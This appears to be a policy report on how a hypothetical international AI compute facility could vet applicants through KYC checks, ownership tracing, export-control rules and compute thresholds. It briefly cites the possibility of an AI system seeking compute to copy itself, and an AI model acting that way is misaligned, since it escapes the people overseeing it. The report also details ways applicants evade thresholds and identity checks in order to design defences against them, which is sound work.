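# Vetting applicants for access to an international AI compute facility

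## What the facility would offer and what vetting must decide

Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models, measured in operations (individual chip calculations) or chip-hours. An international AI compute facility would be one or more data centres that several states govern jointly and that governments, universities, firms and individual researchers use over a network. No such facility exists, and existing pools of public compute are national or regional. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the US National AI Research Resource and the European EuroHPC supercomputing programme as examples.

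A worldwide version of such a facility comes up in discussions of a global limit on AI computing. If states agree to cap what anyone may build or train privately, someone has to decide who may still use large amounts of compute, which first requires vetting applicants to find out who they are. Nobody has run such a facility, so its staff would have to borrow vetting methods from banks, cloud companies, export-control agencies, universities and existing supercomputing centres. We can only infer how well those methods would carry over.

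### Why a limit leads to a shared facility

Early proposals limited the training run, the long computation that produces a model. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a treaty under which states would ban AI systems trained with more than a set number of operations. One article, a single sentence long, commits states to spreading the benefits of safe AI around the world but does not specify who would receive compute.

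Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose capping training runs and forbidding anyone to keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored site. Large data centres could stay where they are under private ownership, with inspectors inside. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues consider this no great burden because cloud customers already work that way.

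So a cap does not strictly require a shared facility. But a laboratory that never owned chips has none to move, and most of the world is closer to that position than to an owner's. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the United States' share of global AI compute at about 75 percent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at 5. (This is Adrien Abecassis, not the David Abecassis who worked with Scher.) A cap on its own would leave that distribution roughly unchanged, and a state with little compute that agreed to one would give up the right to catch up.

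Shared access is one thing to offer such a state in return. Scher and colleagues list access to AI infrastructure among the benefits that could draw countries into their agreement. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general version of this bargain, in which a country gets a share of AI's benefits, including computing power, if it complies with safety rules.

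They also list reasons to doubt that sharing would work. Markets might spread the benefits anyway. Leading states might refuse to share something so valuable. Wider access could put dangerous capabilities into more hands, and powerful states could use access to pressure weaker ones. The argument about markets is much weaker under a binding cap, which restricts the supply that markets would otherwise deliver. The danger of wider access is the main reason to vet applicants at all. Vetting doesn't remove the danger of coercion and may make it worse, because whoever controls the vetting can refuse applicants for political reasons and cite security as the justification.

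All this is a long way off politically. Scher and colleagues write that the will to adopt their agreement does not yet exist. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported in September that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had called on developers to "pace the frontier", and that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis backed the idea without helping to work out the details. The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, but their job is to assess evidence and build agreement among countries, not to hand out computing time.

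### Who could use it under existing proposals

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed the most centralised arrangement. A global moratorium would bar everyone except one highly secure institution from training advanced AI. The institution's users would be its own scientists, who would undergo strict background checks and continuing "lifestyle monitoring". A footnote adds a "compute bank", much closer to a shared facility, which outsiders could use remotely while its operators monitored how much compute they used and for what. Hausenloy and colleagues do not say who would be eligible to use it. They accept that inclusion may conflict with security, and suggest letting many states join the moratorium but few take part in the most advanced research, without saying how to choose those few.

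Scher and colleagues are far more specific, though mostly about machines and computations. Anyone planning a medium-sized training run would have to submit all the code and data beforehand, and on-site American and Chinese inspectors would each have to approve it in writing. States outside the agreement would face export controls on chips. The agreement's articles on training and on gathering chips into monitored sites contain no test of who owns or directs the organisation behind a run.

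Abecassis, Barry and colleagues want mid-sized economies, which they call "bridge powers", to pool their data centres and train frontier models together. They promise member states guaranteed access to AI, and want the partnership to rely as little as possible on compute that is located in non-member states or owned by foreign entities. Ownership would also matter when vetting users, since a company could be registered in a member state but owned from outside. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* also starts from states. It would give control to EU and European Economic Area members and trusted partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada, and use tiers of membership to protect sensitive technology as more countries join.

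Proposed agreements offer little guidance to anyone designing an admissions office. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the enforcement measures in eight proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, but only two would make compute providers check their customers, and two would license developers or users. One proposal does both, so five do neither. The paper examines whether states could enforce a cap, not who deserves access, so the count doesn't show that the other drafters oppose customer checks.

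The omission would matter. Garrido-Merchán applies the work of the political economist Elinor Ostrom to AI. Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities had managed jointly for generations, and the ones that lasted tended to have clear rules about who could use the resource. For pooled compute, such rules would require knowing who the members are.

### Four kinds of applicant and three questions

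A state would apply through a ministry, an agency or a national laboratory. The other applicants would be universities, firms of any size, and individuals such as independent researchers. For each applicant, the vetting officer has to establish whether it is who it says it is, who is behind it, who the compute is for, and what it would be used for.

Banks call this kind of work know-your-customer (KYC) checks. They check a customer's identity, owners and purpose before service begins, and repeat the checks while it lasts. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require KYC checks by companies that rent out large amounts of AI compute. At the time, US cloud providers did not have to verify their customers' identities before giving them access to advanced AI chips.

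Confirming an applicant's identity is fairly easy for a well-known university. It is harder for an individual applying from abroad with a scanned passport, or for a company registered last month. In a footnote, Egan and Heim raise the possibility that the applicant might be an AI system seeking compute for its own purposes, such as copying itself. They want providers to make sure that a legitimate legal entity is behind each request.

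Several terms describe who stands behind an applicant. Companies often own one another in chains, and the organisation at the top is the ultimate parent. The beneficial owner is the natural person who ultimately owns or controls an organisation, whatever name is on the register. A front company applies or buys in its own name on behalf of a hidden party. It can have genuine papers and a real office, and can answer truthfully about its own identity, so an officer who checks only identity will miss it. State affiliation means ownership, funding, direction or staffing ties between an applicant and a government or its armed forces. A public university has such ties almost by definition, so for universities the officer has to judge which ties matter.

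The last question, borrowed from export control, is who will actually use the compute (the end user) and what they will do with it (the end use). The applicant's identity may not reveal either. A university may apply for hours on behalf of a company that sponsors its laboratory, and a ministry of science may pass its allotment to a ministry of defence. International bodies have set conditions on end use before. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, quotes the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes civilian nuclear technology and must ensure, so far as it can, that its help does not "further any military purpose". Belfield wants an AI agency that would similarly widen access while guarding against unsafe development.

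Officers would also compare names against lists of restricted parties. The best known is the Entity List, on which the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) names foreign parties to whom nobody may send controlled goods without a licence. The list dates from a time when controls dealt with physical shipments. Egan and Heim pointed out in 2023 that US rules did not stop foreign entities of concern from renting time on chips they could not buy, and they proposed barring listed companies from renting compute above a threshold. An international facility's members would include states whose own companies are on the list, so whether to use one country's list at all is a political question.

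### Checking the applicant and checking the job

In Scher and colleagues' plan, inspectors examine each job's code, data and number of operations. Even good inspection may not remove the need for vetting, though one could argue that a harmless computation is harmless whoever runs it.

Suppose the facility limits how much compute each applicant can use in a year, and three small companies in three countries each ask for 40 percent of that limit to train chemistry models. Inspectors examine each job and find nothing wrong. But one person owns all three companies, so that person has 120 percent of the limit and will combine the results. An officer can discover this only by tracing the companies' owners. Now suppose a university department applies with honest paperwork, no worrying sponsors and a sensible research plan. The officer makes no mistake in admitting it, but a doctoral student there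 later uses the account to start a forbidden training run, which only someone monitoring the jobs could catch.

Inspection also ends when the job does. A trained model is a file that the applicant takes home. If the real recipient is an army, it may use a protein model that passed every test on site for another purpose. The facility can protect against this only by asking beforehand who will receive the model.

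### Hours instead of chips

Belfield proposes rewarding states that regulate AI properly by letting them import advanced chips. A shared facility would instead give them time on chips that stay at the facility, so a vetting mistake would have different consequences.

Egan and Heim compare exporting chips with selling remote access to them, in an argument about Chinese access to American cloud services. Once a chip has been exported, the exporter cannot recall it or control its use. A buyer can also build a large cluster through small purchases that look innocent. With remote access, the provider can limit an account or shut it off at any moment. Providers already record each customer's chip-hours for billing, and they can convert those hours into operations, so they know how much computing power each customer has used without reading anyone's data.

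The facility could partly reverse a decision to admit the wrong applicant. Cutting off the account would stop further computation, but it would do nothing about models the applicant had already taken out of the facility. An officer could also start a doubtful applicant on a small allotment and raise it later, which a chip exporter cannot really do.

The drawback of remote access is that nobody at the facility ever sees the user. Inspectors can go to a delivery address and count a shipment of chips, but a remote user is only a login and a network connection. Metering is good evidence of how much compute an account uses but very poor evidence of who is using it, because the person who passed the identity check can give a colleague the password or resell the hours without changing the readings.

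A refusal would also harm an applicant more than it does in commerce. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud access partly because the customers would find other suppliers or build their own computing capacity. A chemist wrongly turned away by a commercial cloud company can likewise go to a competitor. Under a hardware limit as strict as Scher and colleagues', an applicant refused by the facility might have no lawful alternative of any size, so a mistaken refusal could end the project.

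### The course of a file

Vetting would probably follow the same order that banks and exporters use. For example, a hypothetical company that wants to train a model for designing battery materials would apply, then go through checks of its identity, ownership, affiliation and purpose, in that order, before receiving a decision. It would be re-checked later.

A company's application gives its registered name, the amount of compute requested, the people who will log in and the intended use. To confirm identity, the officer gets the company's record from the official register, not from the company, and checks that the person who signed has authority to do so. The register shows that a holding company in another country owns 80 percent of the shares, so the officer traces the ownership up to two natural persons. One of them also chairs a research institute that works for a navy, and the officer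 records this under affiliation.

The tie is inconclusive, because both navies and car makers are interested in batteries. But it changes what the officer asks about purpose: who will receive the finished model, whether the institute has any claim on it, and whether the amount of compute fits the work described. A tie like this would normally call for enhanced due diligence, the deeper enquiry reserved for higher-risk applicants. The facility may then admit the company, admit it with a smaller allotment and a fixed list of users, or refuse it. Vetting can err by flagging a legitimate applicant (a false positive) or clearing a disguised one (a false negative).

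Eight months later, the holding company sells its shares. Every answer in the file was true when the officer accepted it, but the ownership section is now out of date. The re-check is meant to catch this kind of change. Because the company was given compute hours rather than chips, the facility can suspend its account while the officer identifies the new owners.

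## Deciding how much checking each request needs

An officer needed several rounds of questions to review the battery company's file. A doctoral student who wants eight chips for a weekend doesn't need that, and if the facility checked every applicant that thoroughly, its staff would have little time left for the few who warrant it. So the facility first has to decide how thoroughly to check each request. US officials and researchers have worked on the same question for cloud companies since about 2021, and a facility could copy much of their work. They rely on two pieces of information, how much compute a customer wants and who the customer is, but they disagree about which matters more.

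### Full checks above a threshold

Egan and Heim proposed that providers run full checks only on customers whose total use will pass a set number of computing operations. They suggested starting this threshold at the scale of the largest models of 2023, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Only a handful of projects would have needed full checks at that level. They wanted the government to review the threshold regularly, because it might have to fall as developers learn to do more with less compute, and could rise if society gets better at coping with AI.

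Egan and Heim suggested a light identity check for every customer and a full enquiry only for those above the threshold. The light check would be based on a 2021 executive order that had already directed the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify the identity of people who open accounts, as a measure against hacking.

The full enquiry resembles what a bank asks of a corporate client. The provider collects the company's name, proof of incorporation, legal form, registered address, tax number and governing documents, and the names of its directors, senior managers and board members. For key personnel and every beneficial owner, it also collects full name, any aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and the number of a government-issued identity document. It checks all this against official registries, asks in general terms what the customer will use the compute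 for, and looks into anyone the customer will sublet the compute to.

Egan and Heim think most of this information is easy to get, because a company has usually given it to its bank already. The customer's purpose is harder to establish. Cloud companies sell privacy, and some offer "confidential" computing that makes it technically impossible for them to look at a customer's data. Heavy chip use can also mean either training a model or running one. A provider's best clues are the kind of cluster the customer orders, how its chips are connected, and the number of chip-hours. A facility under a treaty could probably demand more information, since it wouldn't be competing for customers and inspectors might be reading the code anyway.

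Some customers would trigger a report to the government. The signs Egan and Heim list include a name on the Entity List or the US Treasury's sanctions list, owners or directors with significant ties to a "country of concern", senior managers currently affiliated with research institutions there, and log-ins or large data transfers from there. Other signs are unrelated to nationality, such as funding that the provider can't trace, or a request for much more compute than the leading models normally take.

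An international facility could use untraceable funding and outsized requests as warning signs almost unchanged. Warning signs about countries are harder to apply, because the country of concern may be a member with a vote on the facility's budget. Log-ins and data transfers are available to check only once the applicant has an account, so they can help with re-checks but not with admission.

Egan and Heim's assumption that few customers would be near the threshold probably doesn't hold under a treaty that caps training. They reasoned that AI developers tend to use either very little compute or vastly more than the threshold, but under the treaty nobody could lawfully ask for vastly more. Anyone who wanted to avoid questions would also have a reason to stay just below the threshold, so requests would probably bunch there.

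### The 2024 proposal for cloud companies

In January 2024 BIS proposed a rule to carry out the 2021 order. The rule had no compute threshold, and it would require every American company that rents out computing infrastructure to have a written customer identification programme, though a small company's could be simpler. The provider would identify its foreign customers and verify their identities and those of their beneficial owners. It would also collect each foreign customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, means and source of payment, and the IP addresses used to log in.

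Much cloud capacity reaches foreign customers through resellers, companies abroad that buy it from an American provider and sell it on. BIS proposed that each foreign reseller run its own customer identification programme. The American provider would have to hand over the reseller's written programme on request and stop selling to any reseller that failed to comply.

Size mattered only for a separate reporting duty. A provider that learned a foreign customer was training a large model that could be used in cyberattacks would have 15 days to tell the department. BIS left the technical definition of such a model for later. The October 2023 executive order behind this part of the proposal used 10²⁶ operations as an interim threshold.

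One response, *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), came from i2Coalition, which represents cloud providers, data centres, web hosts and domain registrars, most of them small or medium-sized businesses. A rule without a threshold would reach every one of these firms that rents out infrastructure. Trade groups objected mainly to the cost, the amount of personal data providers would have to hold, and the prospect of foreign customers moving to providers outside the United States. Egan and Heim had raised the last concern in 2023, warning that if the United States acted alone, customers who valued privacy would move to places with looser rules.

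BIS had not finalised the proposal by mid-2025. By then President Trump had revoked the October 2023 order, which was the legal basis for the training reports. The identity checks rest on the 2021 order, so they kept their legal basis. The two rules that BIS issued in 2026, described below, do not finalise the proposal either. Both amend the export regulations, which bind people who ship or transfer controlled goods, and neither requires cloud companies in general to identify their customers.

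A basic identity check on everybody looks better for a shared facility than it did for the American cloud market. The facility would have far fewer users than Amazon, and under a strict cap they could not take their work to a competitor. The objection about personal data would remain, and might be stronger, because the officers holding the data would answer to several governments.

### Customer checks as a condition of a chip licence

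BIS wrote customer checks into a binding rule on 15 January 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). Until then it had refused applications to export advanced AI chips to China almost by default. It now considers each application on its merits if the chip is no more powerful than roughly an Nvidia H200 and the exporter meets a list of conditions. Several of these conditions concern people who will only use the chips remotely.

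The exporter must get a description of the buyer's KYC procedures and pass it to BIS. It must also supply a list of intended remote users who are in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of them. It must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, and that no military user or Entity List company will get remote access.

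Under another condition, a buyer that rents the chips out may not transfer the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to an end user whom the licence application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees. The buyer also may not give a prohibited party remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips. A shared facility could copy this condition for the models that its users take away. The applicant would name the recipients beforehand and agree to ask before adding another. Just as BIS can threaten to withhold the next shipment from a buyer who breaks the terms, the facility could threaten to withhold a user's next allotment.

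The conditions are weaker on verifying that the customer checks work. An independent American laboratory with no financial stake in the deal must test a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips perform as described, but no independent party examines the buyer's customer checks. The buyer describes them to the exporter, the exporter sends the description to BIS, and BIS says it will routinely confirm the relevant facts by whatever methods it thinks fit. The rule states what the procedures should achieve but sets no minimum standard for identifying a customer. A facility that relied on national agencies or universities to vet their own users would have the same weakness unless it audited their vetting.

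### Renting compute comes under export control

Those conditions applied to buyers in China and Macau. A Chinese company could still rent chips in another country, because US export law had long left remote computing unregulated. The law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that its regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud. BIS reaffirmed the position in 2014.

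The Bureau of Industry and Security narrowed that gap considerably on 19 November 2026, when the rule in its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. The rule regulates the chips according to who will use them, without declaring renting to be an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides a significant volume of compute to companies with headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5. That group is the list of more than twenty countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those places. It applies wherever the data centre is located.

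If the Munich subsidiary of a Shenzhen group rents 1,000 H100s in Norway, the rule applies because the ultimate parent is in China. A Chinese citizen could use the same data centre as a member of a Canadian university without triggering the rule, which depends on where an organisation has its headquarters, not on anyone's nationality. The case of a Dutch company in which a Chinese investor holds 30 percent is less clear. The investor is probably not its ultimate parent, but data centres must still perform "robust due diligence" on direct and indirect ownership or control, so they would have to find out about the stake and judge its significance.

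Two officers who apply a headquarters test to the same file will usually reach the same answer once they have traced the chain of companies. But the test treats a bicycle manufacturer and a missile designer from the same country alike, and it requires an agreed list of countries. A facility with Chinese and American members could drop the list but still ask who a company's ultimate parent is, and use the answer to decide whose quota the company's hours count against.

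"Significant" means a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12,000,000, added up across chips. TPP is the US export-control measure of a chip's computing power. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, the count covers a single data centre or several "linked" ones. Data centres are linked if their operators have networked them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't stay under the threshold by splitting a customer's chips between linked data centres.

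The rule also covers changes after delivery. If a data centre bought its chips to serve German hospitals and later starts to provide more than the threshold to companies from the listed countries, its owner or operator then needs a licence. Morrison Foerster explain that this applies even if whoever has the chips had no part in the original sale. Data centres that already served such companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence, or they risk being cut off from future exports.

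BIS made one purpose-based exception to its licence requirement, for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts people see on shopping and social media sites. An exception like this gives applicants a reason to misstate their purpose, since they can use the same cluster to train something else. A facility could still apply lighter checks to harmless work, but only where it can confirm the purpose from the jobs themselves.

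### Supporters, critics and the missing consultation

BIS calls the control on remote access "a logical extension" of the rules on shipping chips, and it is hard to see why a company should need a licence to own a chip but not to rent a thousand. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, says the rule closes a loophole and links it to Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips.

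The November rule goes well beyond the bar on Entity List companies that Egan and Heim wanted. They would have used KYC checks to learn more about other Chinese customers before deciding on further limits. The rule covers every company from the listed countries above the threshold, but it isn't a ban, because BIS will consider licence applications case by case.

Much of the early criticism concerns how the government made the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. (A recent executive order has agencies call AI "super intelligence.") Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule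 that was not written by BIS." Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the Commerce Department used its powers under a 2018 law to skip the usual notice and comment. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect.

Morrison Foerster makes a more substantive complaint, calling "contestable" some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier data-centre projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. Operators of those projects could point to the advice of 2009 and 2014. The firm also suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and the method of adding up compute.

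A facility could avoid both complaints fairly easily by publishing its thresholds in draft and by not applying new ones to allotments it has already granted. It would still have to say whose chips it counts together. "Aggregate" might mean one customer's chips, those of all customers with the same parent company, or those of all customers from the same country, and the same threshold would be strict or generous depending on the definition.

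### What 12 million TPP amounts to

TPP measures speed. It is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives about 15,800 TPP, so it takes roughly 760 H100s to reach the threshold of 12,000,000. At 21,000 TPP per chip, the upper limit under BIS's January policy, it takes only about 570 chips.

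Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so 40 percent of the theoretical speed is a reasonable working figure. In 30 days, or about 2.59 million seconds, the 760 chips would perform

760 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 2.59 × 10⁶ ≈ 7.8 × 10²³ operations,

and in 90 days about 2.3 × 10²⁴. A developer who trained with 8-bit numbers could get up to twice as many operations from the same chips, although the TPP would not change.

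The strictest detailed treaty proposal, by Scher and colleagues, sets its limits far below this. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of those above 10²². A cluster at the BIS threshold would be about 47 times as powerful as the 16 H100s it would leave unmonitored. The table shows how long each cluster would need to reach various limits. The GPT-4 figure is the common outside estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

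| Limit | Operations | 760 H100s | 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored training, Scher and colleagues | 10²² | 9 hours | 18 days |
| Banned training, Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 39 days | 5 years |
| Full customer checks at GPT-4 scale, Egan and Heim | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 years | 100 years |
| Interim reporting mark, October 2023 order | 10²⁶ | 11 years | 500 years |

A customer just under the BIS threshold of 12 million TPP could therefore break Scher and colleagues' ban in less than six weeks, so a facility that enforced a cap like theirs could not adopt the BIS threshold unchanged. The same customer would need about a decade to reach the scale that worried the US government in 2023. BIS says it wants to keep the listed companies from both training and running advanced models. Its threshold looks low as a limit on training a very large model from scratch, and makes more sense as a limit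 on running models for many users or on further training of an existing one.

The calculation also shows that a rule measuring only speed can miss a large job and flag a smaller one. A customer who kept 750 chips busy for a year would never cross the BIS threshold, but would perform more than 9 × 10²⁴ operations, about nine times Scher and colleagues' ceiling. A customer who used 5,000 chips for two days would cross the threshold immediately, but would perform about 3.4 × 10²³ operations, well under the ceiling. Egan and Heim's measure, total operations, ranks these two customers correctly, but the total builds up over time, so it may give little warning. The facility would do best to limit both speed and total operations.

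### An illustrative set of tiers

No precedent offers a ready-made scale for a facility like this. BIS's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have sorted countries into tiers, but American allies and the industry protested, BIS never enforced it, and the November rule formally rescinds most of it. Sorting requests by size is easier to defend among countries with equal standing. The scheme below is inferred from the rules above and Scher and colleagues' limits. A looser treaty would call for larger numbers.

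| Tier | Use in any 12 months | Capacity at one time | What the officer checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Up to 10²² operations (about 7,000 H100-hours) | 250,000 TPP (16 H100s) | Identity of the applicant and each user; names against agreed lists; a short statement of purpose |
| Standard | Up to 10²³ operations (about 70,000 H100-hours) | 1.2 million TPP (76 H100s) | Also registration, directors, ultimate parent, beneficial owners, funding, and who will receive the trained model |
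| Enhanced | More than 10²³ operations, up to the treaty's ceiling | Decided case by case | Also independent confirmation of ownership and funding, a fixed list of users, written limits on where the model may go, and scheduled re-checks |

The boundaries between tiers follow from how many false applicants are needed to do real damage. A group trying to reach the banned 10²⁴ operations through light accounts would need a hundred of them, each with a different verified person behind it. Through standard accounts it would need ten, but each would have to answer questions about owners and money satisfactorily. If the enhanced tier started at half the ceiling, two standard accounts would be enough.

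The student with eight chips for a weekend would use 384 chip-hours, or about 5 × 10²⁰ operations, which is well within the light tier. A start-up that asks for 40,000 chip-hours to train a protein model needs the standard checks. A ministry that asks for 400,000 chip-hours needs the enhanced checks, regardless of its reputation.

Applicants should state all the compute they expect to use, including for failed attempts. Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model can take two to four times the compute of the final training run. The start-up's 40,000 chip-hours might therefore include a final run of only 10,000 to 20,000. If it had requested only enough for the final run, it would soon have needed to request more, and the officer would have struggled to tell whether the extra was for ordinary experiments or a second, undisclosed project.

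The size of a request can't be the only criterion. Egan and Heim concede that some models that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons need little compute. They leave those models to other safeguards, because a threshold low enough to catch them would also catch almost everyone else. A facility could move a request up a tier, whatever its size, for reasons such as work on dangerous pathogens or funding that nobody can trace. The battery company would get enhanced checks because of its owner's navy connection even if it asked for a single chip.

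Some applicants would move into a higher tier after admission as their compute use grew. Egan and Heim want automatic warnings when a customer reaches 50 and 80 percent of a threshold, so that the provider can finish its checks before the customer crosses it. The warnings leave less time for checks when an account has more chips. Sixteen H100s take 18 days to perform 10²² operations, so the 80 percent warning gives the officer more than three days. With 760 chips, the same operations take nine hours and the warning gives the officer less than two hours, possibly in the middle of the night. This is a large part of the reason for limiting capacity in the lower tiers.

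The light tier needs a strict limit because an applicant might get an extra account at the facility for free by using a friend's passport. Scher and colleagues' plan would let someone who owned 16 H100s run them all year outside a monitored site, performing about 2 × 10²³ operations, which is twenty times the light allowance. But that owner would have to buy another 16 chips to double the amount. If identity checks proved hard to fool, there would be a good case for raising the light limit.

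### How splitting defeats a threshold

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so customers began to split large sums across several accounts or days to stay under the threshold, a practice called structuring. Egan and Heim recount that banks largely ignored the reporting duty until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Reports then rose sharply, and so did evasion by customers. Because customers split transactions in response to enforcement, a facility that enforces its thresholds should expect applicants to split requests from the start. Congress made structuring a crime, but a facility could at most close the accounts and ask member states to prosecute.

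A company that wants 8 × 10²² operations could avoid scrutiny of its owners by splitting its request. A single request for that amount would get the standard checks, but ten employees could instead apply as independent researchers for 8 × 10²¹ each. All ten could have genuine passports and plausible projects, and their requests would fall in the light tier, where no officer asks about ownership.

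Technical constraints give some protection against splitting a training run across accounts. Egan and Heim point out that developers prefer one large cluster with fast connections between its chips. A run spread over ten separate accounts at once would be slow and awkward. But the employees can take turns. One of them trains the model until the account nears its limit, then saves it to a file. A colleague loads the file on an account in another name and continues the training, losing only the time it takes to copy the file.

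The remedy is to apply the thresholds to groups of linked accounts instead of single ones. BIS similarly counts linked data centres as one, though it groups suppliers' buildings rather than customers. Accounts would share one allowance if they had the same ultimate parent, beneficial owner or source of payment, or if their jobs started from the same saved model. Those ten employees may have no owner or bank account in common on paper, but nine of their jobs start from a file that another of the accounts produced, and an inspector who sees the inputs can trace that chain. Together the accounts total 8 × 10²² operations, so all ten applicants would face the standard questions, including who is paying them.

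The count also has to run over any 12-month period, not a calendar year. Otherwise an applicant could use two years' allowances within a few weeks, one in late December and the other in early January.

Adding together the usage of linked groups can lead to unnecessary checks. Suppose a large university has 150 research groups that each use 7 × 10²¹ operations a year. Each group is in the light tier, but if the facility combines their usage because they share a legal parent and probably a finance office, the total is just over 10²⁴. Even a historian who transcribes old manuscripts would then face enhanced checks. The facility could count a university's groups separately if the university vouches for each project leader and no group builds on another's model. Weaker links, such as a shared address or internet connection, should prompt an officer to review the accounts but should not merge them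 automatically, since many of a city's start-ups may rent desks in the same building.

Morrison Foerster advise data-centre operators to consider whether to serve customers from the listed countries on separate compute. This is ordinary legal advice, not evasion, but it shows how quickly people reorganise around a rule for adding up compute. Applicants to a facility would reorganise their companies and accounts in the same way.

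If other monitored data centres stayed in private hands, a group could split its compute use among them. Egan and Heim propose that providers share information to catch this, but note that sharing could conflict with customers' privacy and with American antitrust law, which can restrict what competitors tell each other. To protect privacy, they suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find out which customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. A treaty could settle the antitrust question by requiring providers to share the information.

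Egan and Heim also suggest spot checks on companies, and random selection is useful against groups that split their work among several accounts. Suppose the facility picks 5 percent of light accounts at random and gives them the standard checks. An honest student has a 5 percent chance of extra questions. A group with ten accounts has a chance of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent, that at least one is picked, and with 20 accounts the chance is 64 percent. However, a stand-in with a real passport and a rehearsed story may still get through the interview.

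## Confirming the identity of people and organisations

Every limit on an account depends on the facility knowing whose account it is, so even the smallest request needs an identity check. The check ties the account to one real person or organisation, but it can't establish whether the applicant is honest or who is paying them.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which set identity rules for American federal agencies, divide the work into three steps. The checker first collects enough details to single out one person, then confirms that the documents are genuine and the details correct, and finally confirms that the person presenting the documents is their rightful owner. Someone with a stolen passport can pass the first two steps, because the passport is genuine and belongs to a real person, so only the last step can stop them.

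### What an individual has to show

Suppose a researcher applies for compute in her own name and presents her passport. The best confirmation comes from the office that issued it, though NIST also accepts confirmation from regulated data companies whose records trace back to the issuer. An international facility couldn't count on every passport office to answer its queries. But most countries' passports now contain a chip with data that the issuing state has digitally signed, and the facility can check the signature without contacting anyone. NIST reserves its highest grade of evidence for documents with this kind of protection.

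If the name on an applicant's form differs from the one on their passport, the cause is probably a marriage, a different spelling in another alphabet, or a typing error, and a second document can confirm the explanation. An altered photograph or a number that belongs to someone else suggests fraud. NIST also requires a check of death records, partly to catch people who use stolen identities. None of these checks would detect a genuine passport that a government issued in a false name, which is a bigger worry for this facility than for most banks.

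Next she films her face with her phone. Software runs a liveness check, which tests whether a living person is in front of the camera, and compares her face with the passport photograph. NIST's 2025 guidelines include new protections against deepfakes and "injection", in which an attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a prepared video into the software. Bad light or a nine-year-old photograph may cause the comparison to fail, so she should get a second attempt with an officer on a video call before anyone treats her as an impostor.

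When an applicant says she works at a university, the officer checks with the university, using contact details from its website instead of those on her form. If the university doesn't know her, she may have invented the job, or her contract may have ended recently. The officer can also check her publications, which should fit the project. She should be able to reply from an email address printed on an earlier paper or name a co-author who knows her. Without such a link, a name on a paper is weak evidence, because an impostor can claim the work of someone with the same name. A lack of publications means very little if the applicant is a student.

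### Stolen, generated and hired identities

The best public evidence on how people defeat remote checks comes from North Korean IT workers, who have taken remote jobs under other people's names to earn money for their government. Their employers, much like the facility, had to identify strangers they saw only on a screen.

In April 2026 the US Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* described one operation that used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans to get work at more than 100 companies. The department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme* reported a five-year prison sentence for a man who sold stolen identities to workers who then got jobs at 40 companies. Americans also kept the employers' laptops in their homes for the workers, and the department counted two of these Americans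 as the seventh and eighth sentenced in five months. Because a laptop can be kept in one country for a worker in another, an officer should give little weight to a log-in from the expected country.

These cases show that stolen identities are available in bulk. Many of the employers probably did far less than NIST asks, so the cases don't show how a strict check would have performed.

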